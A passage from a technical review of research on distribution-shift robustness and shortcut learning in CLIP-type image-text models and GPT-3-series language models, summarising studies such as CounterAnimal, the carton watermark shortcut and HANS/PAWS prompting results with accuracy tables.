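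This is close to a direct test of the theory of Xue and colleagues, because only the captions change. The result supports their prediction that captions help more when they describe the image well, although the experiment measured accuracy on new tasks, not robustness to shifted inputs. Wording mattered as well as detail. Captions that only listed every labelled object in a COCO image, always using the same word for the same object, gave 59.2%, better than one human caption per image. A model trained on little data seems to learn more from consistent wording than from natural prose.

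More data can make up for poor captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at about 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on Conceptual Captions (web images with cleaned-up text) and 500,000 on YFCC. SimCLR gained little from extra images beyond a certain point, so Santurkar and colleagues wrote that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. Their experiments used at most 2 million images, which makes this a bold extrapolation.

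### Why these studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons and different measures of success.

| Study | Alternative to training on captions | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Human labels, or SimCLR followed by labels from captions | Accuracy on shifted ImageNet tests, given ImageNet accuracy |
| Feuer and colleagues | Labels from captions, with human labels where available | Accuracy on shifted ImageNet tests |
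| Santurkar and colleagues | No text at all (SimCLR) | Linear-probe accuracy on 12 other datasets |

SimCLR trains without captions or labels, so outperforming it shows that captions contain useful information, but not that they are better than labels for the same images. The linear probes were also trained on examples from each new dataset, so they measure how useful a model's features are for new tasks. Fang and colleagues measured what happens when the task stays the same and the images change. Captions could easily improve performance on new tasks without affecting robustness to changes in the images. For example, a caption that mentions a car's make can teach a model to encode the shape of the radiator grille, but this won't necessarily help it recognise a car in a sketch.

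The results of Feuer and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the claim that only the training distribution matters. Fang and colleagues expected models trained on the same images to be about equally robust, but Feuer and colleagues found that robustness differed between loss functions, and that which one did better depended on the dataset. Their classifiers did not see every image that the CLIP models saw, which explains some of this but probably not all. Neither team found that training with captions consistently improved performance on shifted data.

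### CLIP and DINO on ten million images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later measured both kinds of success in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images, going through the data 20 times. DINO, like SimCLR, learns from altered views of an image without any text. The table shows linear-probe accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Contents | CLIP | DINO |
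|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs for ImageNet's classes | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images in ten classes | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Newly collected images for CIFAR-10's classes | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Flowers | Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB | Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |

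Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, CLIP lost 12.8 points and DINO lost 12.9. Between the two CIFAR sets, CLIP lost 7.9 points and DINO lost 6.1. Captions therefore did not protect against these shifts. They helped a great deal with cars and birds, but not with flowers. People often write the name of a car model next to its picture, and without the name, training gives a network little signal for separating two similar cars.

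The comparison is limited evidence about robustness for two reasons. First, ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 contain ordinary images much like those in the original tests, so the comparison leaves out drawings and other changes of style. This matters because Liu and colleagues found that DINO responds more to colour and style, and CLIP more to the type of object and to any writing in the image. Second, the comparison used a new classifier fitted to each model with labelled examples. When Radford and colleagues fitted one to the original CLIP, most of its effective robustness disappeared, so the new classifier could hide an advantage that CLIP has when it works from class names alone.

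Liu and colleagues then connected each image encoder to a language model that answers questions about pictures. The version with CLIP scored 47.5% on questions about text inside images, and the version with DINO scored 40.0%. The two were within 0.3 points of each other on general questions, on reasoning, and on documents and charts. Giving CLIP a large pre-trained language model as its text encoder did not improve the results. A better text encoder had also left effective robustness unchanged in the earlier ImageNet-Captions experiment.

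Ten million images is a small set for this purpose. Liu and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues (2025), who trained language-free and CLIP models with up to 7 billion parameters on 8 billion examples.

### Mixing sources of data

If the training distribution matters most, the next question is what makes a distribution good. Fang and colleagues had compared only two datasets. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used the same training method and type of image encoder to train CLIP models on six sources of captioned images: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo company Shutterstock and two collections from the wider web.

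No source was best for every shift. Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six sources fell on the same line. Every model learned from captions, so their use alone cannot explain why some models were more robust than others. But the captions differed in style and quality between sources, so the images may not explain everything either.

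When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, effective robustness was between the levels that each source gave alone. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one level to the other. Training on all 30 million images gave the same effective robustness as the half-and-half mixture.

Effective robustness is measured relative to ImageNet accuracy, which could explain the 30-million-image result even though those models were trained on every LAION image and many more. If the extra Flickr photographs improve accuracy on ImageNet more than on sketches, effective robustness goes down even if the model gets better at sketches too. A broad mixture therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a particular shift, because robustness depends on which images the mixture contains. Counting tasks raises the same problem in the theory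 of multitask training.

### Near-duplicates and whole styles

CLIP's poor result on MNIST's handwritten digits suggested that the model is robust because its training data already contain most kinds of test image. One way to check this is to remove training images that resemble the test images and retrain the model.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on shifted test sets because its training data contains similar images. ImageNet also contains some images that resemble those in the test sets, so the researchers removed from CLIP's training data only the images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's were. Models trained on the remaining data performed almost as well as before, and much better on shifted data than ImageNet classifiers with the same accuracy on ImageNet. This suggests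 that close matches to the test images are not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

This seemed to show that CLIP does generalise beyond its training data. But removing the sketches most like the test sketches may leave millions of others in the training data. Several of the same researchers tested for this problem, called domain contamination, a year later.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to remove a whole style of image. The researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images, which are mostly photographs, keep the fine texture of real objects. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat or simplified textures. The researchers used most of these labels to train two classifiers to sort the rest of LAION, and set them strictly enough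 that 98% of the images they selected from a validation set were correct.

From 200 million LAION images, the classifiers picked out 57 million photographs, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. The classifiers also showed that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 filtering, or more than 11 million, were renditions. CLIP had therefore trained on many renditions even in the experiment meant to make the tests unfamiliar.

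The team then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images. They tested the models on five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions, after removing test images in the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural (photographs only) | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
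| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions was 21.8 points (55%) lower when it was trained without renditions than when it was trained on random LAION images. Its accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. The random sample also contained many images that the classifiers had labeled ambiguous, which may have contributed to the difference. In the third row, which avoids this problem, replacing 13 million photographs with clear renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

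The loss does not seem to come from too little data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the photographs-only models reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION images on most rendition tests. The team did not control which objects appeared in the photographs and which in the renditions, so missing objects could explain some of the loss. They are unlikely to explain most of it, given how well the same models did on natural images.

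This is one of the most informative results so far on whether many tasks and language make models robust. The photographs-only model trained on 57 million captions with the same contrastive method as CLIP. If every training step counts as a new classification task stated in words, as Radford and colleagues suggest, the model had learned a very large number of tasks. Even so, most of the ability to recognise drawings depended on having seen drawings in training.

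### How much generalisation remains

The model trained only on photographs still scored 17.8% on renditions, while random guessing among hundreds of classes would score below 1%. In this comparison, CLIP keeps about 45% of its accuracy on renditions without clear examples of that style in its training data, and the rest depends on having them. But part of the remaining accuracy is not an advantage over older models, because ImageNet classifiers can recognise some drawings too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that, without such examples, CLIP's generalisation from one style to another falls to about the level of ImageNet-trained models.

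The result is different for shifts between kinds of photograph. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so this part of CLIP's advantage does not come from drawings. It may come from photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, such as chairs lying on their sides and kettles on bedroom floors, which people post online but which are rare in ImageNet. To find out, researchers would have to remove these photographs from the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions. That is harder, because it requires a classifier that can recognise an unusual viewpoint for every kind of object.

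Some of what a model learns from photographs also helps it learn from drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Photographs cannot replace renditions, however. Adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy on drawings more than adding a much larger number of photographs did.

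## Tests for shortcuts in image-text models

The shifted ImageNet sets measure how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of image. They are less useful for finding CLIP's shortcuts, because researchers designed most of them around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. CLIP learned from different images and may have picked up different shortcuts. These tests miss such shortcuts if the same cues also work in the test images.

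Averages also hide shortcuts, since accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could fall from 100% to zero and lower the average by only 0.1 percentage points. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models' accuracy on images where a class's usual spurious cues are strong with their accuracy on images where those cues are weak. The gap differed greatly between classes, but models tended to have large gaps on the same classes (the average correlation between two models was 0.69).

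Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land and water, can be used to test whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Training on 400 million image-text pairs had therefore not stopped the model from using the background. These pictures are artificial, so a test with ordinary photographs would be more convincing.

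### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They took 300 to 800 photographs per animal class from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife sightings, and removed the unclear or mislabelled ones by hand. They then labelled the backgrounds with categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.

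A CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION images classified the photographs, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet class names. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than five points between backgrounds, the team kept the photographs with the best background as the "easy" group and those with the worst as the "hard" group. The test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

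The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Across all the animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy group to 37.0% on the hard group.

The selection guarantees a drop in accuracy for the model used to make it, so results for other models are more informative. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture fell from 69.1% to 45.6%, and every other CLIP model in the main comparison also lost accuracy. An ImageNet classifier with this architecture fell less, from 79.8% to 64.4%.

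Training on more web images hardly helped, probably because a bigger sample of the web contains the same patterns as a smaller one. With one architecture, the drop was 20.9 points after training on 400 million LAION images and 20.0 points after 2 billion. It was 14.4 points with 2 billion images that a filtering network had selected for quality. Larger image encoders also had smaller drops.

To check that the hard backgrounds are unusual, Wang and colleagues searched a larger version of LAION for each animal and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. For polar bears, they found 17 images with snow and one with grass. But for arctic foxes, they found 23 with snow and 26 with grass, although grass was the hard background. Rarity in the training data therefore explains many of the drops, but not all.

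Wang and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's training objective helps against a known shortcut. They gave each of nine object classes its own background colour in 80% of the training images, then changed the colours in the test images. Fine-tuning CLIP with its own contrastive objective did not make it meaningfully more robust than fine-tuning it as an ordinary classifier, even when the captions named the background colour as well as the object.

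That result is a problem for the theory that detailed captions help a model separate an object from its surroundings. Wang and colleagues also prove that CLIP's objective makes simplified linear encoders rely on the background if it takes up much of the image and almost always matches the object. The proof doesn't contradict the theory, because the two rest on different assumptions about the data, but images of polar bears on snow seem closer to the proof's assumptions.

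### Choosing the backgrounds with another model

CounterAnimal appears to show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet classifiers do, but the test favours the ImageNet classifiers because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds. They then repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost between the easy and hard groups.

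| Model | Training data | CLIP chose the backgrounds | ImageNet model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | OpenAI's collection | 23.3 | 18.3 |
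| Classifier, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |

For each architecture in the table, the ImageNet classifier has the smaller drop when the backgrounds are chosen using CLIP and the larger drop when they are chosen using the ImageNet model. Changing the reference test reversed comparisons of effective robustness in the same way. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has its own shortcuts, but poor evidence that it has more than ImageNet classifiers.

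OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lost about 17 points on both versions, so backgrounds that lower the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers also lower CLIP's. Switching from one kind of model to the other replaces some shortcuts with new ones and leaves others in place.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

A photograph of a vulture in a tree differs from one of a vulture in flight in the bird's pose as well as the background. Branches may also hide part of the bird, and it may be further away. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a method that isolates the object before a CLIP model classifies it. For two strong CLIP models, the gap between CounterAnimal's groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points with or without this step, so background cues cannot be the only cause.

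Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure directly how much a model's predictions depend on the background. Their method divides an image into regions with similar content, hides one region at a time from the image encoder, and records how far the similarity between image and class name falls. A larger fall means the prediction depended more on that region. If the important regions for a wrong prediction lie mostly in the background, the method counts the error as background-driven.

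OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones in this study. The background caused only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. These errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Far more errors came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

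These figures probably understate the role of the background. The method assigns each error to one cause, but when two animals look alike, the animal can have the most influence on the prediction while the background still determines which of the two names the model gives. Counting errors also misses photographs that a model gets right for the wrong reason. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel, a bird that lives along fast streams, that CLIP identified from the water around it. If many easy photographs are like this, part of CounterAnimal's drop comes from the loss of a helpful cue, which counting errors would not reveal.

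Agarwal and colleagues also made a more controlled test, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of setting, such as a beach or a kitchen. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. Its accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of this loss may come from flaws in the edited images, but 15.6% of the errors were background-driven, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal.

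The 18 models tested on COVAR include OpenAI's from 2021 and newer ones. The best averaged 56.8% across all of COVAR's variations, compared with 36.4% for OpenAI's smallest model. But newer models did not always rely less on the background. One version of SigLIP 2, a 2025 family of image-text models from Google, scored 63.3% on the images with new settings, compared with 56.5% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but it made more background-driven errors. These made up 25.3% of the SigLIP 2 model's mistakes and 17.1% of ViT-L/14's, or 9.3% and 7.4% of all those images.

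Making the object smaller hurt performance the most. The best model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 39.3%, and the background-driven share of its errors rose from 15.9% to 30.4%. A smaller object covers fewer pixels, which leaves the model little information other than the background.

All 18 of these models match images with text. Models that generate answers often use a CLIP image encoder, and Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal with a choice of 20 class names. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 86.4% to 72.1% under the same conditions. LLaVA-1.5 lost fewer points but a larger share of its accuracy (25% compared with 17%), so connecting an image encoder to a language model did not remove the problem. Both generative models date from 2023, so their scores are not a guide to how the much stronger assistants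 of 2026 would perform.

### The watermark on the cartons

A shortcut can also be hard to anticipate. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, that names carton factories or people to contact there. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 48% on them, compared with its overall accuracy of 76%.

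Li and colleagues then added a transparent watermark with the Chinese word for "shortcut" to every validation image. They could use this word because the models reacted to a watermark even when its text differed from the text in the training images. The table shows each model's accuracy before the watermark was added and the change in points afterward.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Change over all classes | Change on cartons |
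|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| Classifier, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

The ResNet-50 became much better at recognising cartons and much worse at everything else. Li and colleagues found cartons with similar watermarks in LAION and argue that CLIP learned the same shortcut from the web. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a 12-point gain in accuracy on cartons means six more were recognised correctly. The evidence for the shortcut is stronger for the LAION models than for OpenAI's. Adding the watermark to carton photographs raised the average probability of "carton" by 13.8 points in the LAION-400M model, but by only 1.8 points in OpenAI's.

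CLIP's losses on the other classes seem to have a different cause. Over all images, the watermark raised the probability of "carton" by 7.6 points in the ResNet-50 and by at most 0.03 points in the CLIP models. The watermark may have hidden part of each object, since the CLIP models were not mistaking objects such as goldfish for cartons. On this test, CLIP relied on the shortcut much less than ImageNet classifiers did, but it still relied on it somewhat, even though it had not trained on ImageNet.

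### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

A model that can no longer use one shortcut could turn to another, though the argument for multitask training assumes it will turn to a sound feature. Li and colleagues tested this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of cars that a model must classify as city or country cars. In the training data, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

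Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on data like the training set. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, by 11.2 points when only the object was wrong, and by 69.2 points when both were. Either cue could make up for the other when it was wrong, so a test that changed only one would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

The team then applied GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, with labels for the background only. The drop from a wrong background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop from a wrong object grew from 11.3 points to 26.9. With labels for both, the drops were 10.9 points for a wrong background and 3.6 for a wrong object. Training on images with altered textures had a similar side effect on ImageNet. It reduced reliance on texture but raised the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 points to 36.

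Training on broader data sometimes had the same effect. A linear probe on a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images scored 19.8 points lower on renditions such as drawings than on ordinary images, while an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture scored 50.4 points lower. On a test of background reliance, however, the probe lost 10.4 points and the classifier lost 5.4.

Zero-shot CLIP did not show this trade-off. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 3.7 points on the background test, while an ImageNet classifier of similar size lost 6.5. CLIP also lost far less on renditions and about as much on images with altered textures (61.3 points compared with 61.4). This is some of the best evidence in CLIP's favour, because it covers several known shortcuts at once. But researchers first found these shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers, and CLIP may rely on others instead that the tests don't measure.

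### Writing, ambiguous names and ambiguous tasks

Language supervision adds problems that an ordinary classifier has less often. *From What to How* (2025) traces which internal features of CLIP models contribute more than expected to confident predictions for an ImageNet class. Inspecting these features by hand turned up more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- names with several meanings, such as "crane"
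- compound names such as "Egyptian cat", where an image may match only one of the words
- writing in the image
- ordinary visual shortcuts

CLIP was better than linear classifiers at resisting the visual shortcuts, but significantly worse at handling ambiguous names and writing. Larger CLIP models did better on all of these problems.

CLIP's trouble with writing in images results from its training. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or book cover, so reading them helps the model find the right caption. The same ability can mislead CLIP when a user asks it to identify an object. An apple with a sticker that reads "pizza" partly matches "a photo of a pizza", and the class names don't specify that the sticker should be ignored. CLIP's advantage over DINO on questions about text in images comes with this risk.

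The image of the apple with a sticker poses two tasks, recognising an object and reading a word. Many other images also pose several tasks. For example, a photograph of a dog running on a beach could illustrate an animal, an action or a place. *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* reports that the task CLIP favours varies unpredictably from image to image. A user therefore cannot correct for the bias with a general rule, such as always discounting the setting.

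That paper's remedy is a visual prompt, a learned addition to the image input that steers the encoder towards features for the desired task. The same prompt can be used for every image. This shows that the encoder can extract the relevant features, but the correction comes from training on the image side. CLIP's image encoder doesn't receive the class names as input, so changing the words alone can't change which features it extracts.

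### Word order, negation and small edits

CLIP also makes limited use of grammar. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) reviews the evidence, including results from a test called Winoground. Each item in the test has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" would be such a pair. Models like CLIP match the captions to the images only slightly better than chance. Earlier research also found them unreliable with negation, so a search for "a street with no cars" may well return streets with cars.

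CLIP can do well on its training objective without learning either. During training, it has to pick the caption for a picture of a dog chasing a cat from a batch of captions. Hardly any of the others will mention both animals, let alone with the roles reversed, so the words "dog" and "cat" are enough. Word overlap was a shortcut in natural language inference for much the same reason. Tran and Rossetto also cite a 2025 theoretical result that a single shared space for images and text cannot faithfully represent more than one of four things at once: basic descriptions, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations and negation. If that is right, more data of the same kind will not fully solve the problem.

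In their own experiment, they ran 190 video-search queries over about a million still frames with seven CLIP-type models, then edited the queries in ways that should make no difference and compared the rankings. They measured instability as 1 minus a score for how well two rankings agree, with more weight on the top results, so identical rankings have an instability of 0. In a regression across models and types of edit, the baseline instability was 0.568, so even edits that preserved the meaning changed the results substantially.

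Paraphrasing a query, using synonyms, or reducing it to its keywords or nouns changed the rankings a great deal. Shuffling the keywords or nouns made less difference than removing the other words, which again suggests that the models make little use of word order. Typing errors and punctuation caused smaller changes, though adding a full stop should not change the rankings at all.

A large change in the ranking is easier to excuse if the edit also moved the query a long way in the model's text space. Tran and Rossetto therefore define brittleness as

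B = log(instability × D / d),

where d is the distance between the original and edited queries and D is the average distance between different queries. In an invented case with D = 0.5, suppose a full stop moves a query by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, while a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.6. The paraphrase changes the ranking three times as much, but B is about 2.3 for the full stop and 0.4 for the paraphrase. The measured results had this pattern, with the highest brittleness for trivial edits. Tran and Rossetto include changes of case among these, although most of their models returned identical rankings for upper and lower case, so punctuation and typing errors are better examples.

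Newer text encoders helped with some edits. A model with a large language model as its text encoder handled paraphrases better but did consistently badly on queries cut down to keywords. Another model, fine-tuned on text with altered characters, was among the most stable, though neither model was stable under every kind of edit.

### Correcting a visual bias with words

This sensitivity to wording also lets users reduce a bias without retraining the model. CounterAnimal's main results use the single prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging over OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, keeping the photographs and image encoder the same. For the model used to choose the backgrounds, this raised accuracy on the hard photographs from 37.0% to 43.2% and barely changed accuracy on the easy ones. The drop from easy to hard photographs shrank from 30.2 points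 to 23.5.

Part of that improvement is an artefact, because the team had selected the hard photographs using the simpler prompt. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was not used in the selection, and its drop shrank by about a sixth, from 15.1 points to 12.5. *From What to How* likewise reports that more detailed prompts made CLIP more robust, especially against writing in the image, though the gains varied between types of failure. Users can't adjust a classifier with a fixed output layer in this way. But to write a prompt against a particular shortcut, such as a factory's watermark, a user first has to know that the model relies on it.

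## GPT-3 and later language models on shifted data

CLIP takes class names in words, but it can only choose among sentences that the user supplies. GPT-3 both reads and writes text, and its training data contain instances of far more tasks than captions do. If training on many tasks and a language interface make models robust, the effect should be clear in GPT-3 and its successors. Researchers have tested these models on many of the datasets that exposed shortcuts in BERT, often with better results than BERT's. The reasons for the improvement are harder to identify, partly because "GPT-3" in this literature can mean any of several models.

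### The models called GPT-3

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's documentation to trace how the models are related.

| Model | Built from | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | Next-token prediction on broad text (the GPT-3 of 2020) |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Answers written by people, and model answers that people gave the top rating |
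| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Text and billions of lines of public code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | The same method as text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from human comparisons of answers |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat |

OpenAI calls the first models it trained to follow instructions InstructGPT. The last four models in the table make up the GPT-3.5 series. The documentation does not explain how this series' training differed from the original GPT-3's. All six models are now years out of date, so their scores are useful for studying what makes models robust but are weak evidence about current systems.

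The original GPT-3 model, davinci, did not reliably respond to instructions given in plain language. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their zero-shot prompts, it stopped giving usable answers to most questions on most of the datasets they tried. Davinci continued text, and without that cue an answer was often not the most likely continuation. Later variants had learned from examples to respond to instructions.

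### Where the first GPT-3 failed

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ANLI, an inference dataset of hypotheses that people wrote to fool a trained model. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, the same as guessing among three labels. The largest reached 40.2% on the hardest part of the dataset when the prompt included worked examples. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, it scored 36.5, compared with 89.1 for the best specialised system.

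Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the failures involved comparing two pieces of text. GPT-3 did well on trivia and story completion, so broad training had not made it equally competent across tasks. It added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time and five-digit numbers about 9% of the time. The team found fewer than 1% of the three-digit addition problems in the training data, so GPT-3 was not simply recalling the answers. But a model that had learned the general procedure for addition should not lose so much accuracy when the numbers get two digits longer.

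### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Two years later, results on shifted data looked much better. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) compared a prompted model with smaller models fine-tuned on thousands of examples. They call the prompted model GPT-3, but the default was code-davinci-002, the most accurate variant in their early trials.

One test used MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets. Six are used for training, and six others, drawn from sources such as biomedical articles and school textbooks, serve as shifted data. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 81.6 on the training datasets and 62.1 on the shifted ones. With eight examples in its prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 79.8 and 77.2. Its score on the shifted datasets was the highest in the comparison, and the next best was 71.7.

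Replacing the eight examples with ones from each shifted dataset left the average at 77.2. Si and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly show the model which task to do, so it matters little where they come from. Alternatively, code-davinci-002 may have trained on text similar to the shifted data, even when the prompt contained none. Biomedical articles, for example, were new to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the other datasets, but they may have been common in code-davinci-002's training text.

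To test for reliance on known shortcuts, the team used HANS and PAWS, two challenge sets on which training on extra tasks had given BERT mixed results. The fine-tuned models were trained on all of MNLI or all of the Quora pairs, while the prompt contained 16 examples from the same data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | code-davinci-002, prompted |
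|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary) | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS (shifted) | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Quora (ordinary) | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS (shifted) | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |

The PAWS result is a large improvement, but the HANS result is less clear. The prompted model lost only 2.3 points between MNLI and HANS, compared with 12.0 for RoBERTa, though mainly because it did much worse on MNLI. RoBERTa still scored higher on HANS.

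The average HANS score also hides shortcuts that models still use. In each category, half of the pairs are real entailments, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and the other half are non-entailments, where it gives the wrong one.

| Pattern in HANS | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, different order | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | 84.0 | 53.7 |
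| Hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 87.2 | 42.2 |

Simple word overlap did not mislead the prompted model. But given "If the guard slept, the thief escaped", it would often label "The guard slept" as implied, because the hypothesis appears whole inside the premise. It was right in only 42.2% of such cases, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Si and colleagues think this bias most likely comes from pre-training. Sentences on the web usually imply the clauses inside them, so more text of the same kind may not correct it.

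### What the examples and the variant contributed

Few-shot prompts can also introduce shortcuts, and Si and colleagues found a small example on PAWS. With four Quora examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 78.2% on Quora and 80.5% on PAWS. With 16, its Quora score rose to 83.5% but its PAWS score fell to 73.7%, because the model picked up something about Quora from the additional examples that did not hold on PAWS.

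A more extreme case used BBQ, a set of questions about social groups in which some passages contain the answer and others do not. When all eight examples in the prompt were unanswerable questions with stereotyped answers, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions was 2.6%, because it almost always guessed. Adding a written instruction to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when information was missing overrode this bias and raised accuracy to 96.6%. But the model then also chose "unknown" for many answerable questions, and its accuracy on those fell from 97.3% to 51.5%.

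The choice of variant mattered even more. With the same 16 examples, text-davinci-001 scored 42.4% on PAWS, about the same as fine-tuned BERT. Since text-davinci-001 has 175 billion parameters, broad pre-training, a language interface and instruction training, these four together were not enough to make it robust. The smaller text-curie-001 scored 40.1% on Quora and 32.1% on PAWS. Its 8.0-point gap was smaller than code-davinci-002's only because text-curie-001 failed on both tests.

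Size did help in an appendix experiment in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). The prompts contained sentiment examples from one set of film reviews, with labels replaced by unrelated words, and the test sentences came from another set. The smaller InstructGPT models' accuracy was up to 36% lower than when both came from the same set. With one of the sets as the source of the prompts, the two smallest models scored 44% and 61%, and the two largest scored 90% and 92%. The shift was small, however, because both sets consist of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Each score also rests on only 100 test examples.

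### The same models, prompted and fine-tuned

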